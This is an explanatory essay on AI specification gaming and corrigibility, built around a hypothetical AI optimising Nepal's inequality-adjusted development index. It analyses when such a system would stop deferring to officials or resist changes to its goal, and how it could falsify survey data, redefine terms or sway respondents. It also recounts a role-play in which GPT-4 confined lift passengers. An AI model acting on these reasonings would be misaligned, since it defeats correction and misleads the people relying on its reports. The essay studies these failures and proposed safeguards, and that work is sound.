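$$P(p \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, V_w(p)\big)}{\sum_{p'} \exp\big(\beta\, V_w(p')\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ stands for the designers' skill. At zero they choose a proxy at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably they choose the best one. Step 4 is Bayes' rule:

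$$P(w \mid p) \propto P(p \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum in the first formula because it covers every proxy the designers could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. In one approximation, the robot infers what an expert wanted from imagined demonstrations in which the expert behaves as the proxy recommends. The number of imagined demonstrations increases with the skill the designers are assumed to have.

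Step 5 matters because uncertainty alone doesn't make a system careful. A system that maximises average value over the plausible goals acts as if it were certain of the average goal. In the model from Marklund and colleagues, the system maximises the proxy even though it is uncertain about the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds by counting how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and about 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable information about how bad it was. In a second, it had two sensors that agreed on every training map, but one gave lava a reading like the target's and the other gave it a reading like grass. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square.

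Robots that used the inference avoided lava far better than robots that took the reward literally. With the two sensors, they headed for a target that both sensors recognised. The method worked about as well from the raw numbers as with a lava detector. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and targets, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

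### The same inference with the IHDI

Suppose UNDP's economists were choosing between the IHDI and income per head, and expected governments to decide between training teachers and opening mines. A system following the IHDI would train teachers, while one following income per head would open mines. The table shows three goals the economists might have had, with invented values for each plan relative to doing nothing new. The last column is calculated from equal starting probabilities, with $\beta$ set to 1.

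| Possible true goal | Train teachers | Open mines | Destroy high incomes | Probability once they choose the IHDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lives for everybody | 10 | 4 | −20 | 49.8% |
| Whatever the IHDI formula rewards | 10 | 4 | 50 | 49.8% |
| National income, whoever gets it | 5 | 10 | −30 | 0.3% |

The economists' choice almost rules out the third goal, but it doesn't help the system choose between the first two, which agree about every plan the economists expected a government to consider. On average over the three goals, destroying high incomes is worth about 15 and training teachers about 10, so a system that maximised the average would destroy the incomes. A risk-averse system would train the teachers, because the worst case is 5 for training them and −30 for destroying the incomes.

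This works because no ministry destroys its citizens' incomes to improve its score. But ordinary governments already run classrooms where nobody teaches, so the system will assume that the economists took them into account. Suppose the alternative to the IHDI was an index based on test results. A system following the IHDI would fill classrooms, while one following the other index would train teachers. If the economists care about learning, training teachers is worth 10 to them and filling classrooms is worth nothing. If they care only about enrolment, training teachers is worth 10 and filling classrooms is worth 15. Starting from even odds with $\beta$ at 1, the system would conclude that there was only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that they cared about learning.

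The mistake comes from the system's model of human error. The economists probably counted years of school because nearly every country records them, while comparable test results are patchy. The formula can't represent a reason like that, so it treats a poor choice of proxy as a random error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that systematic errors need further work. Assuming less skilful designers helps a little. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability that the economists care about learning rises to 30 per cent. But the system then learns less from everything else they chose, and in the table the probability that they only wanted national income rises from 0.3 per cent to 23 per cent.

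The method also can't identify a goal that is missing from its list. If every goal on the list is some weighting of health, schooling and income, none of them includes people's freedom to go out in the evening, so even a very cautious system would assign no risk to a night-time curfew.

Caution can also make a system miss benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a risk-averse robot avoids a giant pot of gold as well as lava if its designers mentioned neither. A system running Nepal's health policy might reject a cheap new vaccine for the same reason. The researchers expect asking the designers to be the best remedy, and a system that can ask questions doesn't have to rely on a single choice of index made years earlier.

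### Why uncertainty gives a system a reason to accept correction

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an AI act in the same world and receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what the reward depends on. The AI keeps learning this from what the person does. Alan Fern and colleagues described a version in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues developed the idea in 2016.

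The shared reward removes one incentive to deceive. A chatbot trained on people's ratings can gain by fooling its raters. In an assistance game, the AI's reward depends on what the person wants rather than on what they report, so it would gain nothing by fooling them or by falsifying the school census.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues also used this setting in 2017 to analyse when an AI would let people switch it off. For example, a system in Nepal might draft a tax reform and estimate a 70 per cent chance that it is worth 10 to people and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Going ahead without asking is worth 1 on average. If the system shows the plan to officials who can stop it, and they always judge correctly, people get either 10 or nothing, which is worth 7 on average. Leaving the officials in charge is therefore better by the system's own estimates.

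Real officials make mistakes. If they misjudge the plan with probability $e$, whichever kind it is, consulting them is worth

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.3 \times 20\,e \;=\; 7 - 13e$$

This is better than going ahead alone if they are wrong less than 46 per cent of the time, which is a modest requirement.

But the calculation changes as the system learns. After years of studying Nepal, it might be 99 per cent sure that a reform is good. Going ahead is then worth 9.7, and consulting the officials is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$. If the officials are wrong even 3 per cent of the time, the system does better by going ahead without consulting them.

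A system that defers to people only because they know something it doesn't has reason to learn that thing, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The system may not need to defer even while it is learning, if it can learn faster by reading people's messages than by letting them overrule it. Some uncertainty will probably remain, but uncertainty that officials can't resolve gives the system no reason to listen to them.

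A system with an accurate model of what people want would be right to ignore a mistaken official, but a system can also be confident in a wrong model. Take the system whose list of possible goals contains only weightings of health, schooling and income. More data will make it more certain of the best weighting, but will never reveal that people want things the list leaves out. When people march against the curfew, it will treat the march as one of their errors. People most need to be able to switch a system off when its assumptions are wrong in this way, and the argument from uncertainty gives no assurance that they can.

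Designers could instead make it a goal in its own right, ranked above all others, that people can switch the system off. They would then have to define that goal, and the system could game the definition just as it could game an index. For example, if they required a working switch within reach of three named officials, the system could meet the requirement and persuade the officials never to use it.

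### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when the AI had fewer than 20 possible goals to choose from. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game based on Minecraft, in which a person sees the blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant can't see the blueprint, but it can place and break blocks too. The space is only 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but it allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain a point for every correct action by either of them and lose a point for every wrong one.

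A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they warn that this reward might give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place those blocks itself.

Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts from the game so far which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses those predictions to search ahead for good moves, as a chess program does. In simulation, it built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 200 to 158.

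Training the assistant requires a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the choice among eight simulations made a large difference. Two of the simulations assumed that people act almost optimally, and they finished at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. The assistants trained with these two were the worst. The best ones trained with a simulation that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

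The same error could do far more harm in development policy. Parents might take their daughter out of school at twelve because they need her wages to pay a debt. A system that assumed people always choose what they value most might conclude that these parents don't care about her education, and close the school.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the best assistant with 16 people. Each person built a house four times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the new assistant responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often inferred the mistake and broke the rest.

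This is real progress, though building a house is an easy kind of goal. One person had a fixed blueprint, and during training a program that knew the blueprint scored every block. Nobody has such a blueprint for a good life in Nepal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that companies could train chatbots similarly, by giving a simulated user a written task and having a second language model judge whether the chatbot completed it. The second model's verdict would be a proxy, but the chatbot would at least have a reason to ask what the user meant.

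### Goals written in words

AI companies now pursue the same aim less formally. They describe what they want in ordinary language and train their models to follow the intention behind it, without an explicit list of goals and probabilities.

Anthropic published its first set of written principles for its Claude models in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that one of the main problems was that Claude struggled to apply them to new situations, which is roughly what went wrong with Alice's robot. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes a different approach. (Carlsmith is the philosopher who doubted that the fragility argument was conclusive.) The document describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends and, as Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises, explains the reasons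 for them. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) notes that it still contains some absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons.

Written reasons are useful because they give the system information it would otherwise have to guess through inverse reward design. If UNDP's economists wrote that they count years of schooling because they care about learning and lack good test data, the system wouldn't need to infer their purpose from their choice of index, and that one sentence would correct the mistake about empty classrooms.

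OpenAI revised its similar document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The new version has five values, and its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* distinguishes from following instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the new version. A model helping somebody compare job offers may use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it should make those assumptions visible and let the person correct them.

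OpenAI also wants to avoid the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and so puts its own judgement in place of theirs. The blogger thezvi quotes a passage warning against this in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. It must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

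This is a partial answer to the problem of fully updated deference. A model that followed these rules would accept correction because OpenAI told it to, even if it had nothing left to learn from people. But getting a model to keep to such a rule is difficult when it is confident that the people correcting it are wrong.

If Nepal's planning ministry told such a model to raise the IHDI, the model should recognize that nobody meant for it to destroy wages. It should also tell the ministry that filling classrooms would raise the score without teaching anyone, and ask what the ministry wanted. Harder cases would involve real conflicts between the five values. thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

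Writing a goal in words doesn't remove proxies from training either. Azar reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data and rank responses, and a model that learns from rankings is learning from estimates of how well each response fits the text. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Developers would therefore need to test whether a model that understands UNDP's purpose would act on it.

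### Whose wishes count

The planning ministry might reply that it knows the extra pupils won't learn anything and wants the higher score anyway. A model that is faithful to its user's intent would then clearly have to pursue the score, which would be wrong for the pupils. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. The pupils give the model no instructions, so they have to rely on its rules about minimising harm, and it isn't obvious that four wasted years would count as enough harm for it to refuse.

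OpenAI deliberately accepts this kind of result. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, it said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own. It argued that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everybody. It also argued that greater intelligence can't settle which trade-offs to make, because people disagree about them.

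A system that served all Nepalis would face that disagreement directly. Inverse reward design assumes a designer who, in the words of *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), knows the true goal "implicitly", and the Minecraft assistant had one person to help. With many people, there may be no single goal to discover. Imagine that the country is split into three equal groups, which rank three uses of the budget like this:

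| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill farmers | Clinics | Schools | Cash payments |
| Young families | Schools | Cash payments | Clinics |
| City workers | Cash payments | Clinics | Schools |

If two thirds of a country prefer clinics to schools, two thirds prefer schools to cash, and two thirds prefer cash to clinics, even a system that had everyone's rankings would have no majority choice to carry out. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy every condition on a short list of reasonable ones.

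The system could avoid Arrow's result by measuring and adding up the strength of people's preferences. It would then need a common unit for comparing a farmer's wish for a clinic with a city worker's wish for cash, and people who knew the method would have a reason to exaggerate. It would also have to decide whether to give the worst-off extra weight. UNDP made that decision for the IHDI when it set the Atkinson parameter at 1.

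A system that learns what people want still needs something like an index to combine their wishes. The advantage is that this index can be provisional too, and people can revise its weights when they see the results. But somebody has to decide whom the system consults and how it counts their answers. The system can't learn this from people's preferences, because it would already need a way to combine them.

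## Would the system read the index's terms as they were meant?

The formula for the IHDI is exact, but its inputs depend on what words such as "resident", "death", "income" and "year of schooling" mean. A system that treats the index as evidence has to work out what UNDP's economists meant by those words, while one that maximises it has to apply them to cases the economists never considered. People who think any fixed index will fail expect a strong optimiser to settle on whichever reading raises the score most. Others reply that modern AI understands ordinary language too well for this to be a realistic worry.

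The system could stretch a familiar definition, or encounter something so new that it is unclear how the definition applies. It could also understand the definition perfectly and still falsify the data. Fixing one of these problems often does nothing about the others.

### Stretching a definition

Statisticians usually count people as residents of a country once they have lived there for a year or intend to. Suppose a system that runs Nepal's household surveys decides that people with no fixed address and no citizenship papers are only passing through, and leaves them out. If this removes a tenth of all adults, none of whom ever went to school, mean schooling among the remaining adults is 5.0 years instead of 4.5, and the deduction for inequality in schooling falls from 39.8 to 37.0 per cent. Nepal's IHDI rises from 0.437 to 0.448, about as much as it would gain from four more years of life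 expectancy.

Killing those people would have lowered life expectancy for a while, but leaving them out of the count adds no recorded deaths, and it raises recorded life expectancy if they tend to die young.

The system could also change which babies count as born alive. The World Health Organization counts a baby as born alive if it shows any sign of life, however early the birth. Soviet statisticians used a narrower definition that left out very premature babies who died in their first week. Suppose 15 in every 1,000 newborns in Nepal die in their first week, and the system reclassifies all of them as stillborn. Life expectancy would rise from 70.4 years to about 71.5 (70.4 ÷ 0.985), and the deduction for unequal lifespans would shrink, even though no child would live longer.

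Income has a similar weak point. GNI excludes the money that workers settled abroad send to their families, because national accountants class it as a transfer between households. But it includes the wages of people who go abroad for less than a year, since they are still residents. If the money sent home equals a quarter of Nepal's national income, a system could relabel the senders as short-term workers and count all of it. Income per person would rise from 4,726 dollars to about 5,900, and the IHDI to 0.445, though the families would have no more money than before. The higher figure might even better describe what they live on, so a rule against every departure from the usual definition would sometimes keep a worse measure in place.

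Honest statisticians also substitute other measures for the index's terms. *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index using satellite imagery* (Sherman, Proctor and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers calculate an HDI for a single town or district when they lack some of the figures. Indonesia's statistics agency uses people's real spending instead of GNI. A set of estimates for Mexico replaced life expectancy with the child survival rate, and income with an index of household assets. These substitutes are sensible when the usual figures don't exist. But a system with the same freedom and a reason to want high scores could choose whichever substitute gave each district the highest score.

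### Concepts that stop fitting

In all of those cases, somebody at UNDP could say what the word was supposed to mean, but sometimes nobody can. Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, so nobody had to decide which of the two was death. Ventilators could keep such a person breathing, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as a criterion of death. A statistician who wrote "deaths" in a table in 1950 hadn't chosen between loss of brain function and loss of breathing, so a system that looked for the intended meaning wouldn't have found one.

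Indefinite life support would raise the same question, and simulated people would raise a harder one. Suppose a company in Kathmandu runs 300 million copies of a simulated person, each with memories of 15 years at school. If the system counts them as residents, Nepal's mean schooling rises to 14 years and the deduction for inequality in schooling falls to about 8 per cent, though no Nepali has learned anything. Refusing to count them isn't obviously right either, because if the copies have experiences, a system that ignored them could treat them in any way that raised the score. It is also unclear what life expectancy means for a program that its owner can pause, copy and restart.

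*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave this problem its name. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains and how it works, and designers usually write the agent's goal in terms of that model. In the paper's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, so it has to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan.

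De Blanc's method looks for a translation $\phi$ that assigns to each state in the new model a probability for each state in the old one. If $U$ is the old goal, the value of a new state $s$ is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\,U(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the old states. To find $\phi$, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets each model stand in for the other. The agent should be able to take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict there what an action would do, and translate the answer back with as little error as possible. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

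De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four squares and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. The corridor then turns out to have five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the old ends to the new ends and split the middle square about evenly between two old ones, so the agent still headed for the right-hand end, as most people would say it should. This result depended heavily on the agent being able to detect when it was at an end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

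The method might also preserve the wrong things, because it keeps whatever helps the agent predict what will happen, and people may care about something that hardly affects prediction. For example, whether a patient on life support is conscious might make almost no difference to tomorrow's pulse and temperature readings. A translation that fitted those readings well could put conscious and unconscious patients in the same category of living patients.

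In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer suggests that people may be unable to give useful instructions to a much more intelligent AI. He worries about options that humans can't imagine, and mostly sets aside the fear that AI will take instructions too literally. Since no human can give an example of an unimaginable option, he supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them.

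In one of Conitzer's stories, humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they farm the animals and release them beside ant colonies to spear them, and some ants get eaten. The ants could never have ruled this out, because they have no concept of a farm. In another, humans may do only things that ants would recognise, so they can turn an ant with a fungal infection away from its colony but can't develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse. In a third, the ant hill is sacred. Humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants but never move or alter a hill, even if the ants might have liked to live on other planets. In a fourth, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and puts some of them on very fast spaceships. Conitzer doubts that the council's question means anything, because an ant that could understand the choice would be a different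 sort of creature.

Most of the proposals for the IHDI have a counterpart in these stories. Keeping to policies that ministries already use resembles the rule about recognisable actions, freezing UNDP's definitions resembles the sacred ant hill, and learning what Nepalis want resembles the council. The stories assume a gap as wide as the one between humans and ants, so they don't show that the proposals would fail with any AI likely to run a country's development policy soon. Conitzer describes milder cases too, such as an AI that is far better than people at engineering but not at everything else. People can also learn new concepts from each other, as doctors and lawyers did with brain death. Conitzer accepts that language and culture might help people understand a great deal, but he sees no reason to be confident that humans could understand everything important.

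### Falsifying the data

Suppose the system knows exactly what "a year of schooling" means but falsifies survey records, changing zero years to one for a tenth of all adults, none of whom ever went to school. Nepal's IHDI would rise from 0.437 to 0.445, nearly as much as if every adult had really gained a year of school and inequality had stayed the same. The false entries raise the index this much because UNDP's formula gives great weight to the first year of schooling, and they take almost no effort to make.

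De Blanc notes that designers could avoid ontological crises by defining the goal as a number the system receives as input, since its inputs stay the same when its model changes. He wants goals to refer to the outside world instead, because the number is only a proxy for events there, and the system may have a reason to manipulate whatever produces it.

Learned measures add another place to interfere. The study by Sherman and colleagues, one of whom works in UNDP's Human Development Report Office, estimated the 2019 HDI for 61,530 municipalities from satellite images. Their method turns each daytime picture, covering about a square kilometre, into 4,000 numbers that describe its colours and textures, and adds 21 numbers for brightness at night. It averages these over a province, giving more weight to places where more people live, and learns from provinces with known HDIs how much weight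 $\beta_j$ to give each number $x_j$. The estimate for any place is a weighted sum:

$$\text{estimated HDI} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\,x_j$$

Weights learned from large provinces also work for small districts, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. The predictions explain 52 per cent of the differences between provinces of the same country. Within provinces, they explain 53 per cent of the differences between municipalities in Indonesia, 29 per cent in Mexico and 20 per cent in Brazil. The predictions are useful where there is no recent survey.

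The sum of these estimates would be a poor objective for an AI. Municipalities with more roads and buildings tend to get higher estimates, so a system could look for the cheapest visible changes that raise the sum, such as street lamps and empty sheds in crowded places. The estimates would also miss some disasters, and might barely change after an epidemic that killed many people but left their houses standing. When Sherman and colleagues trained the same kind of model on life expectancy alone, it explained only 5 per cent of the differences between provinces within a country.

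These schemes would not raise the national HDI, because Sherman and colleagues adjust the local estimates to match each province's known value. For example, a province with an HDI of 0.60 might have two districts with equal populations and estimates of 0.58 and 0.62. If new lamps raise the first district's raw estimate to 0.60, the average rises to 0.61, so the adjustment takes 0.01 off each. The districts end up at 0.59 and 0.61, and the first has gained what the second has lost. That could still be worth doing if money depended on the ranking. According to *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023), governments and aid agencies already use maps of this kind to direct humanitarian aid and decide who qualifies for social services.

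UNDP's *HDRO co-authors cutting-edge research using AI and satellite imagery to estimate HDI* (2026) says the local estimates should complement, not replace, the official national figures. The adjustment protects the national figure only as long as surveys on the ground continue. If a government cancelled its surveys because satellites were cheaper, no new survey data would constrain the estimates.

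### Is the literal-minded genie out of date?

Many older warnings about AI involve a machine that grants wishes too literally. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

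Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made part of this worry obsolete. He grants that MIRI never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of what people value, but his point concerns a separate task, which MIRI called value identification: producing an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones and that people can consult. MIRI's writers described this as hard because human values are complex. Barnett says that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already do it about as well as an ordinary person by answering questions, and that it usually did what its users meant. In a comment a year later he emphasised that behaviour more, saying that language models generally carry out instructions as intended instead of taking them to a literal extreme.

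This suggests an obvious safeguard for the IHDI. Before the system acts on a plan, a language model could check whether the plan raises human development in the sense UNDP intended. It would surely flag a plan to drop unschooled adults from the survey.

Barnett reports MIRI's reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. He quotes Soares saying that of course an AI could learn about them by reading Wikipedia and watching people. MIRI's 2017 research agenda makes the same point with an analogy to humans, who go on wanting the same things after they learn how natural selection made them. People who learn that it "intended" sex for reproduction don't start to find contraception abhorrent.

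Barnett answers that this covers only half of what MIRI used to argue. A person can fail to do what you want because you wrote the instructions badly, or because they don't care to follow them. He thinks the record shows that MIRI expected both problems to be hard, and that progress on the first should make everyone somewhat more optimistic. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. MIRI's researchers might add that a judge as good as an ordinary person isn't good enough when a strong optimiser is choosing plans to win its approval. Barnett considers that standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the early essays, which discussed capturing the judgements an ordinary person would make.

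Barnett seems right that the oldest version of the fear doesn't fit a model that takes instructions in words. But a model can know what every word in a rule means and still apply the rule strangely. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a role-play in which GPT-4 was a robot lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A passenger had told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside. It released them later, after judging that holding them any longer would probably do more harm than good. This was a single role-play, so it tells us little about how often such things happen.

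Barnett's argument helps only if designers give the system its goal in words instead of training it to raise the computed number, and even then AI systems sometimes cheat on tests whose purpose they can explain. The argument is still a good reason to expect fewer failures from stretched definitions. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer failures involving simulated people, because UNDP's words had no settled meaning in that case. It is hardly a reason to expect fewer false survey entries, since a forger has to understand what a year of schooling is to fake one convincingly.

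### Freezing the definitions

The simplest way to fix a term's meaning is to attach a dated annex to the objective. "Resident" would mean whoever counted as a resident under the rules of 1 January 2027, whatever the system or the statistics office later decided. This would stop the system from dropping unschooled adults or relabelling migrant workers.

Tying the system to an old annex would also preserve mistakes, because the system would ignore UNDP's later corrections. An annex from 1950 would have contained nothing useful about ventilators. Designers could let people outside the system issue new annexes, but the system would then gain by persuading them to adopt a generous definition.

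Statisticians can partly correct for this by calculating one year's figure under both the old and new definitions, then rescaling the new series to match the old one in that year. After the recalculation of India's HDI for 2023, this would mean multiplying all the new figures by 0.685/0.692, or about 0.99, so the change itself would not raise the score. The system could still favour a definition under which future scores would be easier to raise.

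### Judging the future by today's objective

A different approach concerns how the system compares plans. Let $x_t$ stand for conditions in Nepal in year $t$, $u_t$ for the definition of the index in force that year, and $u_0$ for today's definition. A careless design maximises the first of these sums, and a better one maximises the second:

$$\sum_t u_t(x_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_t u_0(x_t)$$

Suppose teaching adults to read would bring the index to 0.460, however "resident" is defined. Redefining "resident" would bring the official figure to 0.520, but the index would still be 0.437 under today's definition. The careless system would change the definition because that gives the higher official figure. The better system would score both options by today's definition, so it would teach adults to read.

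Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard worked on versions of this idea in the early 2010s. Hibbard's version defines the goal over the system's model of the world instead of its raw observations, so the system gains nothing by fooling its own sensors. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues compared agents that could rewrite their own goals. An agent had a reason to switch to an easier goal if it judged the future by whatever goal it would have then, but it had a reason to leave its goal alone if it judged the future by its present goal and foresaw that changing the goal would change its behaviour.

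That second agent would also resist improvements to the index. If UNDP planned to replace enrolment with test results in 2030, an agent that judges its plans by the present formula would expect its later self to neglect enrolment, so it would have a reason to block the reform. Everitt and other colleagues later described agents that plan as if their goal would never change, and so have no reason to seek or prevent a change. Such an agent would accept the reform but would not prepare for it.

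The method also depends on what $x_t$ refers to. If $x_t$ refers to the contents of the survey database, the system can score well even under today's definition by changing zeros to ones. $x_t$ has to refer to the schooling people actually had. The designers must therefore identify schooling within the system's own model of the world, and that model may change in the way de Blanc described.

### Keeping the measurement out of reach

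Designers can make tampering harder without solving any of these problems. They could let the system read survey data but not alter it. A separate agency could run the surveys, calculate the score, and send its own teams to check places chosen at random.

Nepal has 753 local governments. If the system falsified the records of 38 of them, about 5 per cent, a surprise check of 50 chosen at random would have only about a 7 per cent chance of missing them all. If it falsified five, that chance would rise to about 70 per cent, but five places can't raise a national figure by much. Random checks therefore work best against the tampering that would raise the figure most, provided the system can't predict where the inspection teams will go or influence what they report.

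These safeguards do nothing about gaming. An inspector who counts pupils will find the teenagers in their classrooms, as the register says, even if nobody is teaching them. Guarding a satellite does not protect the estimates made from its data, because the system can change what is on the ground. The system could also influence what people tell surveys. If it talks to millions of Nepalis every day, it could encourage them to remember a few weeks in a village class as a year of school, which they would then report in good faith.

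### Borrowing rules from law

Courts have dealt for centuries with stretched wording and cases that lawmakers did not foresee. He et al. suggest using some of the courts' methods with AI. Under the absurdity doctrine, an American court may reject a reading of a law if no reasonable person could accept the result. Precedent keeps later decisions consistent with earlier ones. Records of why lawmakers passed a law help judges apply it, and UNDP's technical notes could serve the same purpose for the index.

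Judges also have general strategies for interpreting laws. Textualists keep close to the words, and purposivists ask what the law was for. If a machine keeps a patient breathing who has no prospect of waking, a textualist system might count every extra year towards life expectancy, because no doctor has certified a death. A purposivist system might leave those years out, because UNDP's health term is meant to represent a long and healthy life.

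He and colleagues tested how much such differences matter, using 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published in 2023. They asked five language models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that required the chatbot to show a desire only for humanity's benefit, the share was more than 85 per cent. On average, all five models tended towards broad readings, but for a few rules most of them tended towards narrow ones.

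They measured disagreement by entropy. When a share $p$ of the judges say that a reply complies and the rest say that it doesn't,

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The disagreement score is 0 if the models all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 1 if they divide evenly. He and colleagues took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and told the models to use one of 12 strategies adapted from legal practice, testing each strategy on 5,000 conversations. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models were given no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement about some of the rules, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

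They also argue, incorrectly, that allowing fewer strategies can never increase disagreement. If ten of 12 strategies count the patient as alive and two don't, the entropy is 0.65. If a court then allows only four strategies, including those two, the entropy rises to 1. The experiments support the method better than this argument does.

Rewriting the rules worked even better. He and colleagues had a small language model revise five rules, then tested the revisions with a larger one that judged each conversation under all 12 strategies. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became an instruction to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm, and average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. A rule to respect everyone's privacy, family and property became a rule not to infringe on them, and entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw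 no substantial change in meaning in the versions that He and colleagues selected. Still, a duty not to infringe on someone's privacy is less demanding than a duty to respect it, and some of the new agreement may come from that difference.

For an index, it also matters who chooses the interpretive strategy. If the system can read the terms literally for patients on life support and by their purpose for migrants' wages, it will choose whichever reading raises the score. Someone else would have to fix the strategy before cases arise and rule on those it doesn't settle. Even then, as He and colleagues acknowledge, consistent judgements need not match what the rulemaker intended. For example, twelve judges could all agree that a teenager in a classroom without a teacher is getting a year of schooling.

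## Does stronger optimisation always turn a good proxy bad?

Even if a system interprets every term in the IHDI as UNDP intended and never tampers with the data, the index it is raising leaves out much of what people care about. Will optimising it harder eventually make their lives worse? Researchers have proved theorems that support either answer, mostly because they start from different assumptions about how the proxy goes wrong.

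### When the index leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that people value, such as health and free time. More of any attribute is better but uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually raises the proxy as far as it can.

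If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Suppose the proxy counts income but not free time, and the robot stops while people still have more than the minimum free time. It could raise its score by turning a little more of that time into income, so it hadn't yet reached the highest score.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the floor is. In a hypothetical example, a country divides 100 units of effort among health, schooling, income and free time. The index is the geometric mean of the first three, but people care about the geometric mean of all four.

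| Free time | Health, schooling and income (each) | Index | What people care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 16.3 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |

A country that starts in the top row gains a lot at first. If free time can't fall below 10 units, because people have to sleep, full optimisation leaves the country at 22.8, which is worse than the best possible result but much better than where it began. It ends up worse off only if the minimum free time is below about 2 units.

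Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem makes this exact. Choose any standard of living, however low. The robot will eventually push people below it if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor and the states that are both possible and up to the standard form a *compact* set. Compactness here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The proof has four steps:

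1. Compactness guarantees that, among the acceptable states, there is one with the highest proxy score.
2. From that state, the robot can take away some of an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a counted one.
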